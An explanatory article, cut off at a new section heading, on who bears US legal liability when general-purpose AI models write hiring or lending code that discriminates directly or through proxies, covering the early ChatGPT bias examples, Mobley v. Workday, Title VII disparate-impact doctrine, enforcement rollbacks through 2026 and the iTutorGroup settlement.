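# Who is responsible when a general-purpose AI model writes discriminatory decision code

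## Decision code written by general-purpose models, and the people behind it

General-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, do many kinds of work, and their makers do not sell them for any one decision. Much of that work is writing computer programs, including *decision code*, which scores, ranks, filters or classifies people so that someone can decide who gets an interview, a loan or a service. Decision code can discriminate by using a *protected trait* (race, sex, age, disability or another characteristic that the law forbids as a basis for certain decisions) or by using something correlated with one. One company makes the model, someone asks it for the code, and an employer or lender runs that code on applicants. US discrimination law developed around employers' own decisions, and lawyers disagree about how it divides responsibility among these parties.

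The problem became public within days of ChatGPT's release. On 4 December 2022 Steven Piantadosi, head of the computation and language lab at the University of California, Berkeley, posted requests he had made to ChatGPT for functions (blocks of code that take in facts and return an answer) in the programming language Python. He had asked for a function to check whether someone would be a good scientist, based on their race and gender. The code classed only white men as good scientists, according to The Story Exchange. *OpenAI Chatbot Spits Out Biased Musings, Despite Guardrails* (Alba, 2022) gives the group as "White or Asian men", perhaps because ChatGPT's answers varied between attempts. Piantadosi also asked for a program to determine whether a person should be tortured. The Intercept reported that the program returned yes for people from North Korea, Syria or Iran. A reporter there then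 asked ChatGPT for code to identify risky air travellers. The code gave higher risk scores to Syrians, Iraqis, Afghans and North Koreans, and to anyone who had visited their countries.

Piantadosi had specified race and gender as the criteria, and ChatGPT chose which race and gender to favor. An argument about blame began immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that people click "thumbs down" on such answers to help the system improve. Piantadosi told Alba he was disappointed that the company was leaving users to fix the problem, and told The Intercept that the outputs "reflect choices of those companies". The day before the thread, the investor Marc Andreessen had posted, in an attack on AI regulation, that "AI is a tool for use by people". None of them was talking about legal liability, and nobody had run the functions on real applicants. But much of the later legal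 argument is also about whether a model is a tool in the hands of its user or a product whose maker chose how it behaves.

OpenAI changed the answer quickly. By the time Alba's article appeared, ChatGPT replied to the scientist request that race and gender were not appropriate grounds. Borji (2023), in *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures*, found that the version of 30 January 2023 cited education, skills and hard work instead. But the fix was incomplete. *It is Time to Develop an Auditing Framework to Promote Value Aware Chatbots* (2024) describes tests in which GPT-3.5, an older model behind ChatGPT, objected to judging programmers by race or by gender. When the request named only age, however, it wrote code that called programmers good if they were between 25 and 40. When the request named both age and gender, the code required men to be over 30 and women to be over 25. GPT-4 objected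 to judging programmers by any demographic feature.

Requests like these are easy to recognise because they ask only for a judgement by race or age. Discrimination is harder to recognise in office work, where someone asks for a program that ranks applicants, the applicants' details happen to include age and sex, and any discrimination is in otherwise sensible code.

### Three ways for code to discriminate

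The plainest is an explicit rule on a trait:

```python
if applicant["sex"] == "male":
    score = score + 10
```

Anyone who reads Python can see what this code does. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, give a similar example, a function that scores candidates and adds points for gender when it should use grades or skills. Chen, Tang and Storer (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, test for such bias by copying each person's record, changing only one protected trait and running the function again. If *f* is the function, *x* the applicant's other details, and *a* and *b* two values of the trait, the code treats that applicant differently by trait whenever *f*(*x*, *a*) ≠ *f*(*x*, *b*).

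The second way is to hand the trait to a trained predictor:

```python
inputs = ["experience", "test_score", "age"]
predictor = LogisticRegression().fit(past[inputs], past["hired"])
scores = predictor.predict_proba(new[inputs])[:, 1]
```

The first line of the code lists the facts to use. The second fits a statistical formula to past applicants and whether the company hired them, and the third applies the formula to new applicants. No line explicitly marks older people down. But if the company has rarely hired anyone over 50, the formula will probably give older applicants lower scores, and if its history shows no such pattern, age may hardly count. Two companies could run the same three lines and get different results, so neither a person nor a model writing the code can tell how badly it will discriminate without seeing the hiring records.

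Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, acknowledge that using a trait such as race, sex or age as an input may or may not bias the predictions, but they consider it a common risk. They asked ten models to write code that either trained a predictor or applied explicit rules, and let the models choose the inputs. The models included such traits in about 88 per cent of cases where the code trained a predictor, and in about 59 per cent where it used explicit rules. They mostly left out irrelevant attributes such as favourite colour, so they were not simply using every available column.

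Then there is the *proxy*, a factor that is neutral on its face but tracks a protected trait:

```python
if applicant["months_out_of_work"] > 12:
    score = score - 10
```

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 10 of the men and 30 of the women have been out of work for more than a year, many of them to look after children. If the deduction drops all of those applicants below the cutoff, 90 men and 70 women remain. Swapping "female" for "male" in a record doesn't change the result because the function never reads that field, so this code always passes the check that catches the explicit rule. To find the disparity, someone has to count how many applicants from each group got through.

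A single line of a résumé can contain several proxies. Derek Mobley, the plaintiff in *Mobley v. Workday* (order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), listed his 1995 graduation from Morehouse College, an all-male, historically Black college. The college's name and the date reveal his sex, probably his race and roughly his age, so a predictor with access to them does not need columns for these traits. Legislators have begun to name particular proxies. An Illinois law in force since 1 January 2026 makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status of HB 3773*, 2024). Bui and colleagues also mention zip codes, but they did not test for proxies.

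US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* is treating a person differently because of a protected trait. *Disparate impact* is harm to a protected group from a neutral practice that the employer cannot justify or could replace with a less harmful one. Giving men a bonus or using age as an input suggests disparate treatment. A deduction for time out of work suggests disparate impact, unless somebody chose it in order to keep women out. Computer scientists' use of "bias" does not match either category exactly. For example, Sun and colleagues count differences by parents' income and insurance status as bias, but federal employment law does not protect those traits.

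### Writing the code and scoring the applicants

In all these examples, a model writes code that people run later. An employer can also skip the code and ask the model to score a stack of résumés.

When a model writes code for screening applicants, it finishes its work before anyone applies. The employer can read, test, edit or discard the code, which applies the same rule to every applicant. When a model does the scoring, it judges each applicant itself, without a written rule to inspect, and may score the same résumé differently on another day. The employer therefore has a chance to catch bad code before using it, but has much less information for checking a model's scores.

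The court in Mobley's case drew a similar line. Mobley had sued Workday, whose software screens job applicants, after more than 100 rejections. The district court let part of the suit proceed on the theory that Workday could be a *legal agent* of the employers, meaning a company that acts on their behalf and subject to their control. It relied on the allegation that the software did not simply apply the employers' criteria "in a rote way" but recommended some candidates and rejected others. The court accepted that spreadsheets and email systems are not legal agents, because nobody has delegated responsibility to them. *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a commentary of the same name in the *Employee Relations Law Journal*, interprets this contrast as suggesting that the degree of automation and decision-making authority mattered to the ruling. On that reading, a model that only writes a ranking function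 is closer to a spreadsheet, while a model that scores applicants is closer to what Mobley alleged about Workday.

The comparison with a spreadsheet understates the code-writing model's role in one respect, because a spreadsheet does not propose the formula. If an employee asks for "a good ranking function" and accepts the first answer, the model chose what counts and the employer only made that choice permanent. Automated rules also attract less suspicion than they should. Hannah Bloch-Wehba, a law professor at Texas A&M, described to The Intercept a "veneer of objectivity" that gives legitimacy to a machine's decision when people would question the same decision from a human. Access to the code is of little use if nobody at the company reads it or knows how to.

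### Developer, vendor, deployer and user

The *model developer* is the company that trains and offers the general-purpose model. A *vendor*, such as Workday, sells a finished decision tool to employers. The *deployer* is the organisation, usually an employer, that runs the decision code on real people. The *user* is the individual who asks the model for the code, often an employee or contractor of the deployer.

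| Role | Can usually see | Can usually control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model behaves across many requests; the request and the code, if its service logs them | Training, refusals, warnings and terms of use |
| Vendor | The design of its own tool, and sometimes its results across many employers | How the tool works and which settings employers get |
| Deployer | The applicants, the code and who passed | Whether the code runs, and who checks it first |
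| User | The conversation, the code and the reason for asking | The wording of the request and the data in it |

Only the developer can change the model for everyone. OpenAI (2025), for example, said in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, that it would not allow their use for "targeted or scaled exclusion". That phrase is broad enough to cover a discriminatory hiring filter. But the developer does not normally see who applied for the job or who got it. If the developer has released the model for download, as with several of the models that Bui and colleagues tested, users can run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot see how they use it.

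The deployer cannot retrain the model, but it holds both the code and the list of who was accepted, so it can count results by race or sex if it has recorded those traits. California now requires some of the necessary record-keeping. In *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination*, the California Civil Rights Department (2025) announced rules requiring employers to keep employment records, including automated-decision data, for at least four years.

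When an employer buys a hiring tool from a vendor, the company that knows about a problem may not be the company that makes the hiring decision. The district court gave Workday's lawyer the example of a vendor that knows its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college and sells it to employers who do not know. The lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination could succeed against an employer only if the employer knew what was happening. The court reasoned that nobody would then be liable for intentional discrimination unless the vendor could be liable as a legal agent. A vendor that had a general-purpose model write the tool is also a user of that model.

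### One request, four variants

An employee in a company's recruiting office has a spreadsheet of 400 applications for a sales job, with a column for each fact about the applicants. The employee asks a general-purpose model to write a function that ranks the applicants, and no vendor is involved. The company runs the function, interviews the top 20 and rejects the rest.

In variant A, the employee asks the model to use the trait. For example, the employee asks for code that marks down anyone over 50, and the model writes that rule. Piantadosi's requests were of this type, except that he let ChatGPT choose whom to favour. The chat log records the employee's purpose, and the remaining question about the developer is whether its model should have refused. Some employees may make such a request without noticing. One of the prompts that Chen and colleagues used lists the columns of a credit dataset,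 including age and sex, and tells the model to use them all. An employee who pastes in a spreadsheet's headings with the same instruction has also asked for age and sex to count if they are among the headings.

In variant B, the employee asks only for a good ranking, and the model adds sex as a criterion. This is close to the set-up of Bui and colleagues, who tell the model in their prompts that it may use any of the listed attributes. No person decided that sex should matter. Yet the word "sex" is in the code, where the employee, a manager or a lawyer could have found it in a minute.

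In Variant C, the model's code uses a deduction for time out of work, which acts as a proxy for sex. Neither the request nor the code mentions sex. The vendor in the court's example about historically Black colleges knew what its tool did, but here it is quite possible that nobody at the developer or the company knows until someone compares how many men and women reached the interview.

In variant D the employee tells an *AI agent*, a model that carries out a task over many steps, to deal with the applications. It writes the function, runs it and emails the rejections. The function may contain an explicit rule, a proxy or a trait fed to a predictor. Nobody has a chance to read the code before it runs, which removes most of the practical difference between a model that writes code and one that scores applicants. Mobley described a similar experience as an applicant, saying in his complaint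 that he applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. The district court thought it plausible to infer from such timing that a machine had decided. It also found nothing in the federal discrimination statutes that distinguishes between delegating a task to software and delegating it to a person. But the court was deciding only whether a suit over a vendor's hiring product could proceed. It did not have to consider the developer of a general-purpose agent that an employee had used on a spreadsheet of job applicants.

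## How US discrimination law judges a ranking rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against discrimination at work. It covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin, while separate statutes cover age and disability. When a court applies Title VII to a ranking function like the recruiting office's, the outcome depends mostly on what the code does and what the company can prove about it, and less on whether a person or a model wrote it.

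The company can defeat a disparate impact claim by justifying the factor it used, but it cannot defeat a disparate treatment claim by showing that the function finds good salespeople, because Title VII rules out business necessity as a defense to intentional discrimination. Applicants can recover compensatory and punitive damages under Title VII only for intentional discrimination. For disparate impact, they can receive back pay and a court order changing the practice.

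### When the code names the trait

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power required its female employees to pay more into the pension fund than men on the same salary, because women live longer on average and so draw more from it. Nobody disputed the averages, but in *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978) the Supreme Court held that the department had discriminated by sex. The Court reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, and that many women die sooner than the average man. Its test was whether the employer would have treated a person differently but for that person's sex. The trait-swapping check that Chen and colleagues run on code comes close to automating that test.

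The Supreme Court also ruled, in *International Union, UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), that a benign purpose does not make an openly sex-based policy neutral. Johnson Controls, a battery maker, had barred women from jobs that exposed them to lead unless they could show that they were infertile. The company wanted to protect any children the women might have.

Both rulings concern sex, but the Age Discrimination in Employment Act uses similar words to forbid disparate treatment of people aged 40 and over. Variant A, where the employee asks for code that marks down anyone over 50, is therefore the easy case. Even if the employee has accurate figures showing that older recruits leave sooner, the function will mark down a 52-year-old who would have stayed for ten years. The function GPT-3.5 wrote to classify programmers as good if they were between 25 and 40 would be unlawful for the same reason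 if an employer used it to reject a 45-year-old. A 22-year-old it rejected would have no federal age claim.

The law makes a narrow exception for a "bona fide occupational qualification", a trait that the job really requires. Employers can invoke it for sex, religion, national origin and age, but never for race. Sales jobs do not normally require a particular sex or age.

Title VII makes an employer liable if sex was a motivating factor in a decision, even if lawful factors also contributed, so a rule that gives men ten extra points is enough. If the employer proves that it would have rejected a woman anyway, she gets neither damages nor the job. Age claims are harder to win, because since *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009) the applicant has to prove that age made the difference. That is often guesswork when a person made the decision, but with decision code, someone can delete the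 line that uses age, run the function again on the same 400 applicants and see whether the rejected applicant reaches the top 20.

### Whose intent counts when nobody asked for the trait

In the pension and battery cases, people at each organization wrote the rule and knew what it said. In variant B, the model added sex as a criterion without being asked, and perhaps nobody read the result. Title VII regulates employers, employment agencies, unions and training programs, and it counts an employer's legal agents as employers. The model cannot violate the statute, so the relevant intent must be that of a person or company the statute covers.

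The rejected applicant can argue that the function became the company's policy when the company ran it. An employer that adopts a hiring manual is responsible for all of it, including pages that no manager read. Johnson Controls lost because its policy explicitly classified workers by sex, whatever the reason, and this code also names sex explicitly.

The company would reply that disparate treatment must be intentional, and that it cannot intend to use a criterion it doesn't know about. The district court in Mobley's case reasoned similarly in its example of employers who unknowingly buy a discriminatory tool. But those hypothetical employers bought a finished product, while the company in variant B had the code available to read.

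Neither the pension case nor the battery case settles the point. The applicant's argument seems stronger where the model wrote an explicit rule, because running the code is then hard to distinguish from applying the rule. It is weaker where the model only listed sex among a predictor's inputs, because the company could not have learned from reading the code which sex the formula favored. If a manager reads the line of code and keeps using the function, the company can no longer claim ignorance.

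Rejected applicants also have trouble proving discrimination because they do not see the code. The court dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination for lack of signs of intent but let his disparate-impact claims go ahead, according to *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* by The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups. The coalition also points out that an impact claim can lead to an intent claim, because it gives applicants access to the company's files during the lawsuit, and there they may discover that the code classified them by race or sex.

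### Disparate impact, from Griggs to the statute

Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general aptitude tests for its better jobs. The lower courts found that it had not meant to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court still ruled against the company, because the requirements disproportionately shut out Black workers and had no significant relation to doing the work well. The company had adopted them without studying whether they predicted performance. In Variant C, the model similarly proposed a deduction for time out of work without any study of sales staff, and the company used it because it sounded sensible.

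Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII in 1991, at 42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(k). *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department lawyers who advise the executive branch, is hostile to much of this law but sets out the order of proof clearly. The applicant must first show that the employer uses "a particular employment practice" that causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

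The main purpose of the 1991 law was to make the employer prove business necessity. The U.S. Supreme Court had held in *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989) that an employer only had to produce some evidence of a business justification, and the workers then had to disprove it. Congress reversed that, so the employer now loses if the court is undecided about necessity.

Congress kept another part of *Wards Cove*, the requirement that applicants identify the specific practice they are challenging. The workers in that case had compared the mostly white staff in a salmon company's skilled jobs with the mostly nonwhite staff on its canning lines, and the Court held that the comparison alone proved nothing about any hiring rule. An applicant therefore cannot rely only on the fact that the company's sales team is mostly male. However, if the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis,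 the statute lets the applicant challenge the process as a whole.

Decision code makes this step easier for the applicant once the applicant's lawyers have it. They can remove the deduction for time out of work, run everything else unchanged and count how many more women advance. This test is harder to run on a trained predictor because its inputs overlap. Deleting one input and refitting the formula may shift the same effect onto another, so a court might have to treat the whole predictor as the practice.

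Employers sometimes point to the final result instead, as Connecticut did to defend a written test it used to choose supervisors in its welfare department. About 54 per cent of the Black candidates passed, against about 80 per cent of the white candidates. The state promoted only from those who passed, but chose 23 per cent of all the Black candidates and 13.5 per cent of all the white ones. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) the Court held, by five votes to four, that the good "bottom line" was no defense. The Black candidates who failed the test had lost their chance at promotion, and promoting other Black candidates did not restore it. By the same reasoning, if the recruiting office's function cuts too many women, those women still have a claim even if the interviewers hire equal numbers of women and men from the candidates who remain.

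### Forty men and twenty-four women

In a hypothetical hiring round with 100 men and 100 women, the function in variant C penalizes gaps in employment and advances 40 men and 24 women. A skills test would advance 38 men and 33 women.

| Rule | Men advancing | Women advancing | Impact ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for employment gaps | 40 of 100 | 24 of 100 | 0.60 | 2.4 |
| Skills test | 38 of 100 | 33 of 100 | 0.87 | 0.7 |

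The *impact ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. For the gap penalty, it is 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.60. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under the guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) as evidence of adverse impact. With 40 men advancing, the company would have needed to advance 32 women to reach that ratio. New York City's hiring-audit law also uses impact ratios.

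Courts also want to know whether the gap could be luck, and for that lawyers use *z*, the difference between the two rates measured in standard deviations:

*z* = (0.40 − 0.24) / √(0.32 × 0.68 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.4

The 0.32 is the share of all 200 applicants who advanced, and 0.68 the share who did not. If men and women had the same underlying chance of advancing, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 15 times in 1,000. Courts often treat two or three standard deviations as significant, so the women have a good statistical case. Chance could easily explain the gap that the skills test produces.

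The two measures can disagree. If 10 of 25 men and 6 of 25 women advance, the ratio is still 0.60 but *z* falls to 1.2. If 40 per cent of 10,000 men and 38 per cent of 10,000 women advance, the ratio is 0.95, well above four-fifths, but *z* is 2.9. The Uniform Guidelines allow for both situations and present four-fifths as a rule of thumb. The second situation matters for software because a company that runs the same function on every application will eventually find almost any difference statistically significant, and a court then has to decide whether the difference is large enough to be important.

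#### What the company has to prove

The company could first challenge the statistics. It could show, for example, that the gap penalty did not cause the difference because the women it penalized had less sales experience and would have missed the cutoff anyway. If that fails, the company has to justify the penalty.

The Uniform Guidelines call for one of three kinds of validation study. The company can show that the criterion correlates with job performance, that it samples the job's actual content, or that it measures a characteristic important to the job. A penalty for time out of work does not sample the work of selling, so the company would probably need to show a correlation. It would have to show that, among the salespeople it has already hired, those with employment gaps went on to sell less. A company that has never hired anyone with a gap has no data for this comparison. The model's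 remark that a gap "may indicate outdated skills" is a hypothesis that a study would have to test.

The Office of Legal Counsel considers all of this far too demanding. It counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements in the Guidelines for a correlation study alone, and argues that an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. It would presume most selection procedures to be job-related and condemn only those with no plausible connection to the job. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, states the older understanding that a screening device has to measure what the job requires. The choice between these standards would probably decide variant C. A manager's testimony that sales contacts go stale would probably satisfy the Office's standard, but under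 Burrows's the company loses unless it has evidence about its sales staff.

#### What the applicants can still prove

If the company justifies the penalty, the women can propose the skills test as a *less discriminatory alternative*, a practice that serves the same business need with less harm to the protected group. The ratio of 0.87 helps their case, but they must also show that the test identifies good salespeople at least as well as the penalty does, at a cost the company can afford. The statute refers to an employer that "refuses" the alternative, so if nobody had ever suggested a skills test, the company would argue that it hadn't refused one.

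How much accuracy an employer must give up is disputed. In an example from lending, Upstart, which uses AI to price loans, agreed to let a civil rights law firm monitor its model. According to the Leadership Conference, the firm found no proxies for race but found lower approval rates for Black applicants, and it proposed changes that would narrow the gap. Upstart declined because the changes made the model slightly less accurate. The firm thought the loss was "so small as to not be meaningful" and believed a court would require the changes. By contrast, the Office of Legal Counsel says that in employment, the employer's judgment should prevail if the cost or effectiveness of an alternative is reasonably debatable.

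Alternative ranking rules have become easier to find. The Leadership Conference relies on research into "model multiplicity", the finding that many formulas usually predict an outcome about equally well. An employee can have a general-purpose model write twenty ranking functions in an afternoon and compare their results by sex. Choosing a function because of those results also carries legal risk, since *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) limits the race-based steps employers may take to avoid a disparate-impact suit.

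### Age, credit and housing

Suppose the gap penalty also screens out people over 50, who tend to take longer to find work after a layoff. The Supreme Court recognized disparate-impact claims by older workers in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), but on easier terms for employers. Under the age statute, an employer can defend a practice by proving that it was based on a "reasonable factor other than age". The employer does not have to prove that the practice was necessary, and applicants cannot defeat this defense by pointing to a better alternative. In *Smith*, a city had given larger percentage raises to junior police officers, who were mostly younger, to match pay in nearby forces. The Court found that reasonable and ruled for the city.

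Courts disagree on whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. The relevant clause forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in ways that deprive "any individual" of opportunities because of age. The federal appeals courts based in Chicago and Atlanta, each sitting with all its judges, have read "employees" to exclude applicants. Title VII supports that reading, because Congress added "or applicants for employment" to its parallel clause in 1972 but did not add those words to the age statute. In *Rabin v. PricewaterhouseCoopers* (2017), a federal district court in California gave more weight to "any individual" and let applicants sue.

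Workday has challenged *Rabin* in Mobley's case (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). It argues that the decision depended on deference to the EEOC's interpretation of the statute, which the Supreme Court ended for federal agencies generally in 2024. The district court disagreed that *Rabin* depended on deference, and Workday asked for permission to appeal in March 2026. Until a higher court decides, a 55-year-old applicant whom a ranking function screens out by accident may have a claim in San Francisco but not in Chicago.

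Credit and housing have their own statutes. The Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, but warned against imposing liability for a statistical disparity alone. The Court has never ruled on whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers it too, and impact claims under that act have relied on a federal regulation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from that regulation, and the housing department moved in January 2026 to withdraw its own rule. The credit change matters more, because housing claims still have a Supreme Court decision behind them. Coding faults can be ordinary, as recent cases show. SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants, failed to count housing vouchers properly, although they paid about 73 per cent of the holder's rent.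 SafeRent settled for almost $2.3 million, according to the Leadership Conference. The student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million in July 2025 after Massachusetts accused it, under federal and state law, of using a model that it had never tested for disparate impact.

### Who still enforces the law on disparate impact

Since January 2025 the federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law, although Congress has not changed Title VII. On 27 January 2025 the EEOC took down its 2023 guidance on AI in hiring, which had explained that the ordinary test for adverse impact applies to algorithmic selection tools. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability. Chang notes that the order also told agencies to give low priority to enforcing it, including under Title VII. That September the EEOC told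 its staff to close pending charges that rested only on disparate impact.

Other agencies followed. On 10 December 2025 the Justice Department repealed the disparate-impact parts of its regulations under Title VI, the law that covers organizations receiving federal money. The Education Department did the same for schools in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission, previously a possible route for complaints about AI vendors, stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases because it considered them beyond its authority, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

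In its opinion of 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel went beyond enforcement priorities and interpreted Title VII itself. The Office argues that nearly every hiring criterion has a lower pass rate for some group, so an employer who fears disparate-impact suits has a motive to adjust results by race. The government may not order employers to discriminate by race, and in the Office's view it also may not pressure them to do so by threatening liability. To keep Title VII constitutional, the Office would read the disparate-impact provision as a way to detect hidden intent, and impose liability only where the facts make intent likely. Most of its argument is about race, but the reading would apply equally to the women in the worked example. It would nearly abolish claims in variant C, where no person chose the proxy or knew of it.

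*Griggs* is difficult to reconcile with this reading, because Duke Power lost despite findings that it had no discriminatory intent. The Office replies that there was good reason to suspect the company, which had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. Former heads of federal employment agencies have published a rebuttal, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* summarizes. They object that the Office relies on Justice Scalia's solo opinion in *Ricci*, and that the Supreme Court has for decades treated the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible. The wording of the 1991 law also supports their view, because it requires the employer to prove necessity and its impact provision does not mention intent.

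Federal agencies are dropping the Uniform Guidelines one by one. The government's personnel office removed them from its own hiring rules on 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The Labor Department's version for federal contractors ended on 26 October, in the repeal that Crowell & Moring's *OFCCP Completes Overhaul of Federal Contractor Compliance Framework* describes. By October, the EEOC's proposal to rescind its version had gone to the White House for review, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported. The agency's published agenda projected that the rescission would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Employers would then lose the EEOC's four-fifths line as a planning target, though courts could still use the ratio, which was never binding on them.

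The EEOC can still pursue disparate treatment, which covers variant A and arguably variant B. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the agency's enforcement plan still lists hiring technology as a priority, but the executive order makes it difficult to act on unintentional discrimination. That leaves variant C to private applicants and the states. The Office's opinion does not bind courts, as Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) advised employers, and it leaves private and state-law claims in place. An applicant must file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII, but the agency cannot block the suit by declining to investigate.

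Without an investigation, applicants have to assemble the statistics themselves, and each rejected applicant knows only their own result. State agencies can help where state law allows. New Jersey's civil rights division has said that the state's discrimination law covers algorithmic tools with a disparate impact, and California's rules on automated hiring decisions took effect in October 2025, according to Harris Beach Murtha's *AI-Assisted Hiring in 2026*. Republican-run Texas also has a disparate impact law. The Texas Labor Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *Burden of Proof in Disparate Impact Cases*, closely follows the federal provision, including its allowance for decision processes that can't be separated into parts.

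The Supreme Court may soon narrow or confirm the federal claim. Law360's *Employment Authority* reported in October 2026 that the Court is due to consider a disparate-impact case that could affect employment law.

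## The view that the employer who runs the code answers for it

For an applicant who sues over a ranking function, the obvious defendant is the company that sent the rejection. On one view, that company should answer for the function no matter who or what wrote it. Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, traces this view to a principle older than any AI statute, that employers are responsible for the discriminatory results of their screening tools, including tools made by others.

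Duke Power, the employer in the Supreme Court's first disparate-impact case, had bought commercial aptitude tests. The Court judged the company by the tests' effect without asking who had written the questions. Under the later Uniform Guidelines, employers could not rely on a test publisher's reputation in place of evidence that the test was valid.

In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), Arizona let its employees put part of their pay into retirement plans run by outside companies it had selected, all of which paid women a smaller monthly pension than men who had saved the same amount. The Supreme Court held the state responsible because it had chosen the companies, even though it had not written the tables they used to set pensions. The ruling covered only future contributions. The Court added that an employer who can't find an outside company willing to treat women equally must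 provide the benefit itself or not at all. By the same reasoning, an employer that can't find a lawful screening tool has to screen applicants some other way.

The policy argument is mostly about incentives. The employer decides which facts count, has the list of who passed, and can test the code on last year's applicants before using it on this year's. If it could escape liability by showing that a model had picked the criteria, the safest choice would be never to read the code. The employer is also the only party that can give a rejected applicant an interview.

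These points are stronger when an employee had a general-purpose model write the function. A company whose recruiter copied code from a chat window has no vendor to blame, whereas a bought tool comes with a contract, and perhaps a promise that the vendor has tested for bias or will cover the cost of a lawsuit, although Colorado has banned some contract terms that shift liability. The law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell, in *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*, expects disputes over such promises and tells employers to expect questions about bias testing for both custom-built and bought tools.

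In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge McMahon called this the largest mass termination in the agency's history and rejected the government's argument that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination in it. McMahon compared the argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "the devil made me do it". Creel and Rynarzewska, in *Why AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Are More Dangerous to Employers*, expect employers to make the same argument in court and think it could easily fail there too. McMahon's ruling was about the Constitution, so it does not settle what Title VII requires of a private employer.

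Under a Connecticut statute, an employer's use of automated decision technology has been no defense to a discrimination complaint since 1 October 2026, according to Brightmine's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law*. The state's business association, CBIA, warns its members in *Connecticut Regulates AI in Employment Decision Making* that they may be responsible even if the output came from someone else's platform. Bias testing can still help an employer. Shipman & Goodwin's *Connecticut's AI Responsibility and Transparency Act* notes that a court or the state's human rights commission may consider how good, recent and broad the testing was.

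### iTutorGroup's age limits

The closest precedent for a discriminatory ranking function is *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*. The defendants, three linked companies, hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the EEOC (2023), they programmed their application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and turned away more than 200 qualified applicants. In Python the alleged rule would take two lines:

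```python
if (sex == "female" and age >= 55) or (sex == "male" and age >= 60):
    reject(applicant)
```

One applicant ran the trait-swapping check by hand and exposed the rule without seeing any code. She applied with her real birth date and the software rejected her. She applied again with a later birth date and got an interview, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*.

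The EEOC sued in May 2022 under the age statute. iTutorGroup denied the allegations and argued that its tutors were independent contractors, whom the statute does not protect. The two sides planned to gather evidence first on that question and then on the rejected applicants, but they settled before the second stage. The judge approved the settlement on 8 September 2023.

iTutorGroup paid $365,000, which comes to less than $1,850 for each rejected applicant. The *Consent Decree* (2023) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, in the version the parties proposed that August, forbids the companies to screen tutors by age or sex, or to ask for a date of birth before making a job offer. (It gives the alleged cutoffs as "over" 55 and 60, a difference of one character in the code.) If the companies start hiring in the United States again, they must first warn the EEOC and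 train everyone involved in hiring, and must interview the people they allegedly rejected for their age. They had already stopped hiring there when they settled, so those interviews may never take place. The injunction lasts five years, or three years after hiring resumes if that is later.

Greenberg Traurig's *EEOC Secures First Workplace Artificial Intelligence Settlement* quotes Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC at the time, drawing a general rule from the case: "Even when technology automates the discrimination, the employer is still responsible". The settlement is weak support for a rule that broad, because iTutorGroup admitted nothing and the court made no findings. The EEOC also alleged that the companies had chosen the age limits themselves, so the case resembles variant A, and nobody had to decide who is responsible when software supplies a criterion that no person asked for.

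### A bought tool at Sirius XM

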